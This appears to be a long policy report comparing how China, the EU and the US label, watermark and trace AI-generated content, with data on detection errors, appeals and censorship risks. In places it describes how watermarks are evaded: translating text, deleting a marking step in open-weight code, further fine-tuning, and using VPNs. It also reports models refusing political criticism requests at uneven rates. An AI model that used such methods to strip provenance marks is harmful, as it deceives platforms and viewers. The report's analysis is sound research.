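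The EU row needs more caution than the other two. When Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test, the AI Act's marking duty covered new AI systems but not yet older ones, and some tools had been adding marks voluntarily for years. The test therefore can't separate the effect of EU law from what the companies would have done anyway. Indicator ran its two audits before the duty began, so they are better evidence of what voluntary schemes achieve on their own.

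No study yet measures China, the EU and voluntary schemes by one method, so any claim that one of them labels a larger share of AI content relies on different files, platforms, dates and definitions. A fair test would be relatively simple to design. Researchers could post the same AI-made files, with and without their marks, and the same human-made files on Douyin, Rednote, TikTok and Instagram in the same week, then count missing and wrong labels. Douyin and TikTok would be especially useful to compare because ByteDance developed both, but they operate under different rules.

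### Who gets flagged by mistake

People whose work is wrongly labelled as AI-made can't easily prove that they didn't use AI. On Chinese platforms, digital artists receive a "may contain AI" notice so often that some now livestream themselves drawing, OCPL reports. Rednote and Weibo users also complain of getting the notice on posts they wrote using a popular template. Some of them look for ways to avoid it, and their methods also help people who are hiding AI content.

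Even experts cannot always tell whether an AI label is wrong. Rijsbosch and colleagues found five posts with a platform's AI label in which they saw no clear sign of AI, even after examining each for a long time. The platform may have been mistaken, or it may have detected a reliable mark of AI in a fake too convincing for the researchers to spot.

Watermarks should produce fewer such disputes than classifiers, but they don't work equally well for everyone. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Who Gets Flagged?* and found the clearest problem in text. When native and non-native English speakers used AI under the same rules, such as only to correct grammar, the non-native speakers' essays had stronger watermarks because the AI changed more of their words, so more of the text carried the pattern.

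The green-list watermark shows how this happens. Suppose that half the words a person writes are green by chance and that 90% of the AI's words are. In a 200-word essay, a native speaker accepts 40 of the AI's words, which gives about 116 green words. A non-native speaker accepts 100 and gets about 140. If a university flags essays with 130 or more green words, it will accuse only the second student, although both followed the same rule. The university would be wrong to conclude that AI wrote the essay, because the flag correctly shows only that AI contributed to it.

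Running watermarked text through a translation program reduces detection to little better than chance. A multilingual forger can therefore evade detection more easily than an honest student who needed help with English.

Researchers tested audio watermarks in 25 languages and found that, after certain alterations, detectors wrongly reported a watermark in women's speech more often than in men's. Error rates also differed by language, with odd results for Georgian and Esperanto. Nemecek and colleagues found no published test of whether watermark detection in images works equally well across cultures or groups of people. Of the seven widely used sets of watermark tests they examined, only the one for audio reported results by language or group.

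One remedy is to set a different cut-off for each group, requiring a stronger signal before anyone accuses a non-native speaker. But the person running the detector would have to know who is a native speaker, which raises privacy problems. Publishing error rates for each group would be a more modest start, but neither the EU's rules nor China's require it.

Appeals can undo some of the harm from wrongly labelling human work as AI-made. Of the 40 platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to challenge such a label in the spring of 2025, and only Medium said that people reviewed what its detection tools flagged. YouTube has since let creators remove a label that its detection system applied, but not one that rests on stronger evidence, such as a signed record.

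### Whether labels change what viewers believe

Several of the experiments that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels help people recognise AI content, and users generally say they want them. However, a label doesn't fully cancel a deepfake's influence on viewers, and it can make people doubt a true claim illustrated with an AI picture.

Some experiments found that when some posts were labelled, people became more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label, presumably because they took the missing label as a sign that the content was real. Partial labelling is therefore more dangerous than it looks from the 33% figure alone, because the unlabelled two thirds of deepfakes could become more convincing if viewers learn to expect a label.

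Labels also don't reliably change what people do. Some studies found that labels reduced engagement, but Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. Viewers can also miss a label or not understand it, as happened in China in the autumn of 2026, when short-video accounts showed an AI-generated boy called Xiaohai crying about his poverty and his single-parent home. Older viewers bought the goods he was selling, and some travelled alone by train to visit him.

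Zhang Limei (2026) wrote in *Workers' Daily* that the accounts had followed the rule and marked the videos as AI-generated. Some platforms had also added a warning. But the letters were small, and many viewers either didn't notice them or didn't know what "AI-generated" meant. Zhang argues that the label had become a pass for fraud, and wants platforms to check who runs such accounts and whether their stories are true. An audit that counted only labels would have rated all of these videos a success, though we don't know from this case how many other people read the label and kept their money.

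## Tools and content from outside a regulator's reach

A good deal of AI content doesn't pass through the AI services that a regulator can give orders to, so rules on those services don't reach it. A person can run a model at home without any company's service, use a tool that a company offers only in another country, or repost a video made abroad.

### Models that run on the user's own computer

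The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer doesn't see what people make with the model and can't recall the copies.

A closed service such as ChatGPT can mark its output because the company controls the program that produces it. With a downloaded model, the user controls the program, and if marking is a separate step after generation, the user can remove that step by deleting a single line of code, according to *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026).

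Researchers are trying to train watermarks into a model's weights, so that the model produces the watermark in ordinary use. But further training can erode it. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested this by training watermarked copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on about 60 million more tokens of web text. All four watermarks tested, including one named "Unremovable", became harder to detect.

Further training can make a model's marked text much harder to detect. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports tests with a detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. The detector caught 70% of the model's texts after 300 steps of further training, but only 37% after 1,500 steps. The best rival methods caught 48% and 23%, respectively. At the 37% rate, a platform checking 1,000 texts from the model and 1,000 written by people would catch 370 of the model's texts and wrongly flag 50 of the human ones.

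Users can also weaken the watermark unintentionally when they train an open model on their own examples to make it better at a task, as many people do.

### What the EU asks of open-weight developers

Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't cover bare models, so a developer that publishes only the weights has no marking duty, but whoever builds them into an app for the EU does. If a private user then deletes the marking step and posts a deepfake for fun, regulators probably can't punish anyone under the Act's marking and labelling rules. However, the European Commission suggests that marking at the model level may be part of the safety measures that developers of the most capable general-purpose models already owe.

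The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in their weights during training, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*. The final Code only encourages model developers to add watermarks at the model level.

Signed metadata depends on a secret key, but users can extract a key that comes with a downloadable program and use it to sign false records. The Code therefore doesn't require signatories to keep the key confidential where local use makes that impossible. It requires most signatories to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but those who release open-source systems or models need only alert users to this as good practice.

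These allowances are reasonable because a stricter Code would have required something nobody can yet do reliably. They also mean that signing the Code does little to close the gap.

### Seedance 2.0 at home and abroad

ByteDance offers its video model Seedance 2.0 under different rules in different countries. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the ways to use it, including the editing app CapCut (Jianying in China), ByteDance's two cloud services and outside resellers. The labelling measures apply to the Chinese services but not to the overseas version, which OCPL found leaves out the visible watermark by default.

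ByteDance's account is more favourable. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) states that CapCut puts visible watermarks and C2PA records on AI content, and that Seedance videos also get an invisible watermark. Both accounts can be true because the default depends on how someone accesses the model. The internet company Cloudflare publishes developer settings in which the watermark option for Seedance 2.0 is off unless the developer turns it on. CapCut's promises cover its own products, so we can't tell from them which hidden marks a reseller's videos carry.

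A user in Chengdu can reach the overseas version through a VPN, which makes the connection appear to come from another country, and then post the video on Rednote. The video has no caption, and Chinese law doesn't require the overseas service to keep a log of who received it. Unless the service wrote China's embedded mark into the file, Rednote has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection. China can block a foreign service, as Indonesia blocked Grok, but users can get around the block with a VPN. OCPL concludes that no country can close this gap alone.

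### How far the AI Act reaches

The AI Act covers foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU or whose output people use there. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) predicts that this will include many non-EU companies, since most public AI apps and websites are open to Europeans. CapCut began offering Seedance 2.0 in parts of Europe in March 2026, so the marking duty applies there. That duty concerns embedded marks, so omitting the visible watermark can be lawful in the EU, even though a Chinese service couldn't omit it from the same video by default.

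According to the guidelines, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of a tool's output in the EU doesn't by itself bring the provider under the Act if nobody offers the tool there. For example, a company that offers an image app only in Brazil doesn't acquire EU duties just because someone reposts one of the app's pictures in Lisbon.

The Commission is stricter with deployers. A foreign company that posts a deepfake on the open internet must label it, because the company can foresee that Europeans will see it. Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) warns American businesses that this duty probably applies even if they didn't have a European audience in mind.

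These duties are harder to enforce abroad. A large company with European customers could lose access to that market, but an anonymous website can ignore EU regulators. When the EU's ban on nudification tools began, only one of ten popular sites appeared to be offline, the one operating under Estonian law.

Under the AI Act, a private person who reposts a foreign deepfake has no duty to label it. China puts a duty on whoever posts the content, wherever it was made. China's approach works better for foreign content because the person reposting it is usually within the regulator's reach. However, that person may not know that the content was made with AI.

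The Commission's election guidance under the DSA recommends that labels stay on content when people share it on the same platform, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*. That doesn't help when someone downloads a video and uploads it to another platform.

### Can platforms read each other's marks?

A European platform could read China's mark with little trouble. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes the official guide for images. The mark goes into XMP, a widely used metadata format, and the guide gives the field names and even sample code. (The Chinese standards committee adopted it on 28 August 2025, four days before the labelling duty began.)

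*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a C2PA record is stored in the file in a separate container built on an ISO format. One picture can therefore carry both marks, and a company that sells in China and Europe may need both.

| Mark | China's rules | EU Code | Platforms that must look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's "AIGC" field | Required in files | Not enough alone, because the signature is optional | Those in China |
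| C2PA record | No substitute for the AIGC field | Meets the commitment on signed metadata | Large ones under California law, from January 2027 |
| Watermark | Encouraged | Required for most content | None in China or the EU |

The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata.

A foreign platform may be able to read a mark without being able to trace the file. If it finds the value 1 in China's field, it can tell that AI made the picture, but the item number beside it may be meaningful only to the company that issued it. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* notes that no globally recognised system exists for numbering individual pieces of content.

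Watermarks are harder to share, and fact-checkers currently have to try one company's detector after another. The Code requires signatories to make this easier by 2 February 2027, and they can choose how:

- a common method for sending a query to the right company's detector
- a public "signpost" in the content that tells software which detector to use
- a shared detector that any signatory can join
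- another solution that works comparably well

ByteDance wasn't on the November list of signatories, so this deadline didn't bind it. Nor does the Code make any platform run the detectors.

### What is left after a file crosses over

Suppose a Chinese tool makes a picture with both the AIGC field and a C2PA record, and someone posts it on Instagram. Instagram may label it, but a downloaded copy will usually have lost the original marks. Another person then uploads that copy to Weibo and honestly declares that AI made it. Weibo finds no mark, so it writes a new one with the value 2, for "possibly AI-made". Everyone followed the rules, but the picture returned to China with weaker evidence of its origin than the firm evidence it started with.

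The latest C2PA specification lets checking software use a watermark or fingerprint to look up a file's lost provenance record in an online store, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). This works only if the watermark or fingerprint survives any editing, the software supports the method used, and somebody has kept the record. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that companies use methods from a shared list.

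### Common standards and worldwide habits

An international standard, ISO 22144, was still a draft in May. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that compliance with the AI Act will in practice depend on this standard and C2PA. It also describes US government guidance that metadata should survive when social platforms convert files. An ISO standard would give regulators a text that no single country or company owns, but they would still have to order platforms to read the marks and leave them in place.

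Companies can spread a country's rule beyond its borders, because exporting all files the same way is simpler than exporting them in several ways. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (July 2026) announced invisible watermarks, C2PA records and visible labels for the new model, which CapCut was about to release across Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. The video tools Kling and HappyHorse wrote China's metadata field into files that researchers then uploaded to Western platforms. Britain has no marking duty like the EU's, according to Faegre Drinker, but British viewers can benefit from marks that companies add for other markets.

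Companies apply a mark outside the places that require it only when it suits them. OpenAI, for example, announced its text marks only for the EU, where the law requires them. Companies will probably apply a mark worldwide if customers don't notice it, and limit an unpopular one to the places that require it.

### Does this favour control at the platform?

A fake video from a home computer, an overseas tool or a foreign account usually needs a large platform to reach a mass audience in the regulator's country. The platform is easy to identify and often has local staff and revenue, so a regulator can make it act without finding out who made the video. This is a reason to regulate platforms, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving AI services alone.

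But the platform still needs evidence that AI made the video. If the AI service added no mark, the platform has to rely on the uploader's honesty or an error-prone classifier. Open-weight models make classification harder because people can keep creating unfamiliar variants. A stricter duty on platforms wouldn't solve this, and it could lead them to flag more human work to be safe.

Platforms also act only once a fake exists, and they may never see it. If classmates pass a fake nude around in private messages, only the AI service could have stopped it, by refusing to make the picture.

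The gaps are a good reason to make platforms check for marks, as China does and the EU doesn't. But they don't justify relaxing the duties on AI services, because platforms can only detect marks that someone has added.

Defenders of control at the AI service can also reply that most people use mainstream tools. Most of the best-known AI developers have signed the Code, and the European Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have released open-weight models. The Grok scandal supports this reply. People could already make fake nudes with specialist apps, but the number of these images rose sharply when X put an editing tool next to users' photographs. Many of the people who used it would probably not have installed a model at home to do the same.

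A rule that covers most AI content can still miss most of the deception. Suppose people post 100,000 AI videos, 95,000 of them from tools that add marks. If 1,000 of the videos are meant to deceive and 600 of those come from tools without marks, then 95% of all the videos are marked but only 40% of the deceptive ones are. Nobody has published the real figures. They would depend on how many deceivers switch tools, which gets easier as open-weight models improve.

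## How each form of control can be misused, and what guards against it

Governments that want to control speech online often pressure the companies that carry it, because companies are easier to reach than speakers. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) places states, the companies that run the internet's infrastructure, and speakers at the three corners. In what Balkin calls "old-school" regulation, the state threatens speakers with fines or prison, while in "new-school" regulation it threatens or co-opts companies, which then police the speakers. Any law that applies AI content rules at a chokepoint is new-school regulation, even if its purpose is reasonable.

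### Why companies give in

When the state punishes a company for what other people say, the company tends to block too much speech. Balkin calls this collateral censorship. A newspaper will usually defend its reporters because it hired them and edited their work, but a platform has no such tie to any one of its millions of users.

Suppose a platform earns €2 a year from someone who posts political parodies made with AI, and its lawyers estimate a one in 10,000 chance that the parodies will lead to a €50,000 penalty. The expected penalty is €5, so the platform saves money by dropping the user, even though the parodies are almost certainly lawful.

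*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) cites a federal court's finding that, under Pennsylvania's law on blocking child pornography, internet providers cut off about 1.2 million innocent websites to block 400 addresses. In all but one of the 400 cases, the provider complied without waiting for a judge. In the remaining case, the attorney general issued a press release that in effect accused the provider of abetting paedophilia.

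Private parties can exploit companies' caution too. Diebold used copyright notices to suppress documents about flaws in its voting machines. Most internet providers complied, although Kreimer considers the copyright claims plainly improper.

When a company blocks a post, it stays down until an employee or a program decides otherwise, whereas the speaker in a court case can normally keep speaking until the state proves its case. Balkin compares blocking by a company to the old practice of requiring a censor's permission to print.

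A chokepoint that can label content already has most of the tools needed to suppress it. Once a platform's software detects an AI mark, it can hide the post or stop recommending it as easily as it can show a notice. Kreimer adds that each company in the chain can identify speakers as well as block them. Police can use an item number to trace a satirist as well as a fraudster.

### From a mark to a name in China

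Suppose a woman in Chengdu uses a Chinese AI service to draw a local official sleeping through a flood. She sends the file to a friend, who posts it on Weibo. The police can identify the friend through the Weibo account, as they could before China had AI labels. The label embedded in the file may also lead them to the woman, who never posted anything.

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| From the file to the AI service | The 2025 measures require the service's name or code in the mark |
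| From the file to one item on that service | The measures require a content number |
| From the content number to the woman's account | Inferred: the service must have stored the two together |
| From the account to her real name | The 2022 deep-synthesis provisions require services to verify users' identities, for example by phone or identity-card number |
| From the service to the authorities | The 2022 provisions require companies to give inspectors data and technical help |

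The third link is the weakest. The six-month logging duty in Article 9 of the 2025 measures covers only copies without the visible label, but OCPL interprets it as covering everything a service generates. The measures don't expressly require a service to index its logs by content number, although any service that numbers its output could easily do so. Article 12 also directs services to share more label information to combat crime, but it doesn't specify with whom, or whether this includes users' names.

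The CAC openly wants traceability. In the article that Geopolitechs translated, the CAC official Yu Yonghe describes a closed loop that ends in "end-to-end traceability". Yu says the labels help courts identify forged evidence and shops stop refund fraud, and acknowledges that listing every platform in the mark would make tracing easier. Yu gives cost, not privacy, as the reason for not requiring this, so the CAC might reconsider if storage and processing became cheaper.

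A trace can also lead to the wrong person. Because the mark needs no signature, someone could copy the content number from the woman's drawing into a fake. An investigator who trusted the number would investigate her first.

There seems to be no public case of Chinese police using an embedded mark to find someone, and they often don't need the mark to do so. In June 2026, police in Shehong, Sichuan, announced that they had punished a woman for publishing a fake story written by ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) reports that police found the post on Toutiao, another ByteDance service, during routine online patrols. The mark matters more when someone other than the content's creator posted it.

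### Fraud, panic and jokes

The official case for these powers is strong when fakes put people in danger, for example by drawing rescuers away from those who need them. In July 2026 Chinese authorities detained four people and penalised 23 others over AI-made flood and disaster content. OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the videos and images caused panic and disrupted emergency work in several provinces.

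Political fakes can also deceive people on a large scale. After the actor Yu Menglong died in September 2025, AI videos showed mass rallies against the government over his death, though no such rallies appear to have taken place. Lingua Sinica's *Manufacturing Dissent* reports that the videos drew hundreds of thousands of views and comments, and that many viewers believed them. But many people had real questions about how Yu died, and a platform told to remove the fake videos could easily remove posts asking those questions too.

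One way to judge the official justification is to ask whether a clear label would have prevented the harm. It probably would have for the floods and the rallies, where the harm depended on people believing what they saw. In other cases, the authorities objected to something a label couldn't fix.

China's broadcasting regulator ran a month-long campaign in January 2026 against AI versions of literary classics, revolutionary dramas and national heroes. The targets included videos that distorted the original themes and characters, according to *Chinese regulator plans monthlong crackdown on AI-manipulated videos* (MLex, 2025). *AI 'remix' videos may violate law* (Cao, 2026) describes a popular example that turns the Monkey King of *Journey to the West* into a grotesque figure with vulgar lines. Parents worried about the effect on their children, and the videos may infringe copyright. These concerns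 are legitimate, but few adults would mistake the videos for the original series.

In the clearest case of a joke treated as a rumour, Chinese authorities detained two men who claimed online that two male giant pandas had "successfully mated" and posted a seemingly AI-generated picture. The claim was apparently a spoof, but Newswav's *Two men detained in China* reports that officials treated it as fabricated news. The false story might mislead some readers, though it is hard to see how it endangered anyone.

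Officials also invoke the state's reputation. In June 2026 they closed accounts that had published AI-made military content. OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026) lists three harms: the content misled the public, damaged soldiers' reputations and undermined military morale. Labelling the content as AI-made would help with the first. But accurate reporting can also damage reputations and morale, so officials could cite those two harms to justify removing content that deceives nobody.

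Ge Chen, a legal scholar at Durham University, argues in a report by the American think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025) that China's AI rules extend older controls on speech. A 2018 law prohibits defaming officially recognised "heroes and martyrs". Under a 2013 interpretation by China's top court and prosecutors, online defamation is serious enough for criminal charges once it reaches 5,000 views or 500 shares, which a popular AI video can do within hours. Chen also cites defamation prosecutions over criticism of Mao Zedong and Xi Jinping.

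Police accuse critics of spreading rumours even when those critics haven't used AI. In September 2025, two days after the labelling measures took effect, a man surnamed Meng made scornful comments about a military parade in Beijing. Police detained him and accused him of insulting others and spreading rumours, ThePrint reported.

Even people who believe what they post can get into trouble. The CAC publicised a case about a false population statistic that state television thought an AI system had miscalculated. According to Sixth Tone, police detained three people they had traced the rumour to and warned six others who had spread it.

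These cases show that Chinese authorities punish jokes and criticism as rumours, and treat AI content the same way. None is a clear example of officials punishing a critic only for a missing label. Such a charge would be convenient for officials because an unlabelled AI cartoon can break the labelling rules even if its criticism is accurate, whereas to prove a rumour they should have to show that a claim was false.

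### Appeals in China

The 2025 measures contain no appeal procedure. If a platform wrongly flags someone, they can complain to the platform and then sue, as Tang did successfully in the Beijing Internet Court. Nobody has published how many of the court's disputes over platform penalties concern AI.

Under general Chinese law, someone the police have punished can ask for an administrative review or sue. There is little public record of anyone doing so successfully over AI content. Chen writes that Chinese courts are subordinate to the Communist Party, and that no judgment has ever cited or interpreted the constitution's free-speech clause.

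Tang's victory is compatible with Chen's account. The court had to decide whether a company had a reasonable basis for its penalty, which it could do without challenging any official. A critic of the government would need a judge to rule that the state had gone too far, and a judge is much less likely to do that.

Some suppression leaves users with nothing to appeal. Chinese AI developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and their models' answers. If a chatbot refuses to draw a sleeping official because of these rules, there is no post for a platform to remove, and no authority has issued a decision about the user.

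### The European Union: too much removal or too little enforcement

The main risk of over-removal comes from the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks. A platform worried about a fine may delete doubtful satire because that seems safer than labelling it. Balkin criticised earlier European rules on similar grounds, including a German law that gave social media companies 24 hours to remove many kinds of illegal speech after a complaint. The AI Act's labelling rules carry less of this risk because they don't order anyone to remove a deepfake.

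Outsiders find it hard to assess how often platforms label AI content instead of removing it. The DSA requires platforms to give users reasons for their moderation decisions and to send these to a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram removed the content or reduced its reach in 99.97% of the decisions it had tagged as "synthetic media". Instagram may use the tag only for posts it has already decided to restrict, so this figure may not reflect how it treats AI content overall. The researchers couldn't filter the database for labelling decisions, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the four platforms they studied chose a label over removal.

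No one knows how much lawful content platforms remove by mistake. The legal scholar Daphne Keller notes that a few absurd deletions become public, but we can't tell how many others go unnoticed.

The European Commission's role creates a different danger, that diplomacy could influence enforcement. The DSA requires national regulators to be completely independent, but it puts the Commission in charge of supervising the largest platforms, and the Commission also proposes laws and negotiates trade with the countries where those platforms are based. Vergnolle reports intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA. The Commission's case on Grok was still undecided in December 2026. The legal complexity of such cases may explain this, but the public can't tell whether diplomacy has also played a part.

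As under the AI Act, the courts mainly protect companies from excessive enforcement. If the Commission lets an investigation stall, the courts have no final decision to review, and a victim of Grok's pictures has no easy way to force the Commission to make one.

Users have stronger rights against platforms in the EU than in China or the United States. Under the DSA, they have at least six months to challenge a removal or a loss of reach, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the challenge. They can then take the dispute to court or to an independent body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. But it isn't clear that these rights cover a wrong AI label that leaves a post's reach unchanged.

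The DSA also gives researchers access to public data on the largest platforms, but this has been of little use for studying AI labels. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms' research interfaces leave out the labels that the platforms add, so the team had to collect posts with its own software. Anyone checking whether a platform labels one party's AI videos more often than another's would face the same obstacle.

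### Private power and informal pressure

Without binding rules, companies can suppress content on their own initiative. Balkin describes platforms as private governments that often apply their rules arbitrarily and without due process. *Who Do You Sue* notes that speakers in the United States have few or no legal rights when a platform takes down their posts. The conservative commentator Dennis Prager sued YouTube for limiting access to his videos and lost. Some courts have also found that making a platform carry a post would violate the platform's own First Amendment rights.

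In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) expects companies to use free-speech law against rules that would protect their users' speech. For example, a law requiring platforms to explain their AI labels could face the same kind of challenge that xAI brought against California's law on training data.

Companies become more powerful when they make rules together. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels". If one platform wrongly treats a photographer's pictures as AI-made, the photographer can publish them elsewhere, but if every platform relies on the same list of trusted signatures and a software maker is missing from it, none of them will trust its signatures.

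Governments can pressure private companies to control content without passing a law. Reason reported that at 2017 hearings on Russian propaganda, Senator Dianne Feinstein told Facebook, Google and Twitter that they had to do something about the misuse of their platforms, "or we will". Her threat was public, but officials can also make such threats privately.

The US Supreme Court has prohibited such threats but made them hard to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it. The Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Four weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a case about federal officials who had urged platforms to restrict posts on Covid-19 and elections. The plaintiffs couldn't show that the officials,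 rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the past restrictions or were likely to cause new ones.

Someone whose AI parody disappears from a platform faces the same problem, because they may never learn that an official asked the platform to remove it. In *Orwell's Armchair*, Bambauer (2012) argues that open censorship by law is preferable to such indirect pressure. California's election deepfake laws support this argument. Christopher Kohls could read the law that applied to his Kamala Harris parody, sue the state and win. If the governor had instead persuaded X to hide the video, Kohls might have had nobody to sue.

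Provenance records can also endanger people who need to stay anonymous. WITNESS, a group that helps people film human rights abuses, has long warned about this. C2PA's core standard doesn't record a person's name, but a signed record may contain the time, place and device. If only a few people were on a street when the police beat someone, these details could identify who filmed it. The person filming could leave the record out, but viewers who have learnt to expect one might then dismiss the footage as fake.

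### What holds companies back

Competition offers some protection. A user who dislikes Instagram's labels can move to X, and a company that traces its customers may lose them to one that doesn't. Competition works poorly as a safeguard when users can't see what a company does, or when rivals all follow the same standard.

Certification makes private rules more predictable. C2PA publishes a list of conforming products, so a rejected company can at least compare its product with those that were accepted. But some of the coalition's founders, such as Adobe and Microsoft, also make products that carry its records, so allowing appeals to someone outside the industry would make the process more credible.

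Meta's Oversight Board comes closest to a private court. Meta set it up and finances it through a trust, and has promised to obey its decisions on individual posts, though not its advice on policy. In February 2024 the board called Meta's rule on manipulated media incoherent and recommended labelling more content instead of removing it. Meta announced new AI labels that April, partly in response. A company that created such a board could abolish it. No other big platform has set up an equivalent.

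According to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), the board has also tested ten leading AI models, some of them from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. HRIC suggests that a model can absorb a country's censorship from its training data, even if no government controls the company.

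### Who can check a watermark?

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all its text, using a method based on Google's SynthID. Users couldn't switch it off. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and many suspected that the watermark secretly identified them or made the model's code worse. Anthropic denied both. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) argue in *Watermarks Without Verification* that outsiders can't confirm either side's account, and that this is a bigger problem than the watermark itself.

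The published version of SynthID for text carries no information about the user. But a company could give every customer a different secret key, then run its detector on a text with each key in turn. The matching key would identify the customer. Nothing in the text would reveal that the company was doing this, so published samples can't prove or disprove Anthropic's assurance.

Tracing a text to one customer by key would be much harder than detecting AI text in general. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of texts, a company with a million customers would get about 10,000 accidental matches for each text it checked. It would need long texts and a far stricter cut-off to find one person. A company with five corporate customers would usually get no accidental matches, so the method could be practical there.

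Nemecek and colleagues tested what they could on two freely available models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using Google's public watermarking code. For each of 500 questions, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it. The two unmarked answers used different random seeds (the starting numbers for the model's choices between words), so comparing them showed how much answers vary without a watermark. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

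| Test | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won by watermarked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Correct programs, with and without the watermark | 61.8% and 61.4% | 60.7% and 63.8% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

The watermark affected prose no more than a new random seed did, and it reduced the share of correct programs on only one model, by about three percentage points. The users' fears about quality therefore look exaggerated. But detecting the watermark in code was barely more accurate than guessing. A company might switch it off for predictable text such as code, and nobody outside the company could tell, even though EU law generally requires detectable marks in text.

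These results concern the public version of the method, and a company's own product may use different settings. Outsiders could test only one claim on Claude itself, that the watermark added no hidden characters or extra tokens, and their tests supported it.

The detector creates a further conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's plans for a public detector, the company would set the cut-off, decide who may use the tool and handle disputes about its results. A student wrongly accused because of the detector would have to appeal to the company that runs it. Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI-generated text to be detectable but doesn't require anyone independent to check the detector.

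Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies, and a company could adopt the first two by itself:

- Release matching texts with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no.
- Disclose the watermark's settings, including when the company switches it off.
- Let accredited auditors inspect how the company assigns its keys, and give people a way to dispute a result outside the company.
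- Agree on a common test that reports errors by language and type of content.
- Build a common way to query every company's detector.

Publishing the settings wouldn't reveal the secret key, and Nemecek and colleagues expect that it wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove. Some experimental watermarks would also let anyone check a text with a public key that can't be used to forge the mark.

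Outsiders can read China's "AIGC" field or verify a C2PA signature without the AI company's help. An official or company could therefore most easily make false claims about a file's origin with a mark that only its own detector could read.

### The same five safeguards in each system

| Safeguard | China | EU | Voluntary control in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Detailed for labels, vague for detection and rumours | Detailed, but "technically feasible" is open to dispute | Usually, but companies can change them at will |
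| Reasons given | A court made one platform explain itself; the CAC often gives few details | Platforms must explain restrictions, and the AI Office must publish its final decisions | Only if the company chooses |
| Appeal | Complaint to the platform, then court | Complaint to the platform, outside dispute body, then court | Varies by company; Meta has its Oversight Board |
| Independent audit | No outside audit of the regulator | Yearly audits of the largest platforms, at their own expense; none of watermark keys | None required |
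| Court able to overrule | Yes against platforms, rarely against the state | Yes against platforms, national authorities and the Commission | Yes against the state if pressure can be proved, rarely against platforms |

The EU has the most complete safeguards, and its advantage is greatest for people who want to challenge the state and a platform in the same dispute. A Chinese user has a reasonable chance against a platform but very little chance against the authorities. An American can defeat a state law, as Kohls did, but has almost no legal means of making a platform restore a post.

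All five safeguards work best when someone has made a decision that others can see. Much of the misuse described here involves no such decision, such as a phone call from an official, a chatbot's refusal or an investigation that never ends. Published data would help most with platforms' undisclosed handling of posts. If research interfaces included AI labels and changes in a post's reach, researchers could check whether a platform treated the government's AI videos more leniently than the opposition's.
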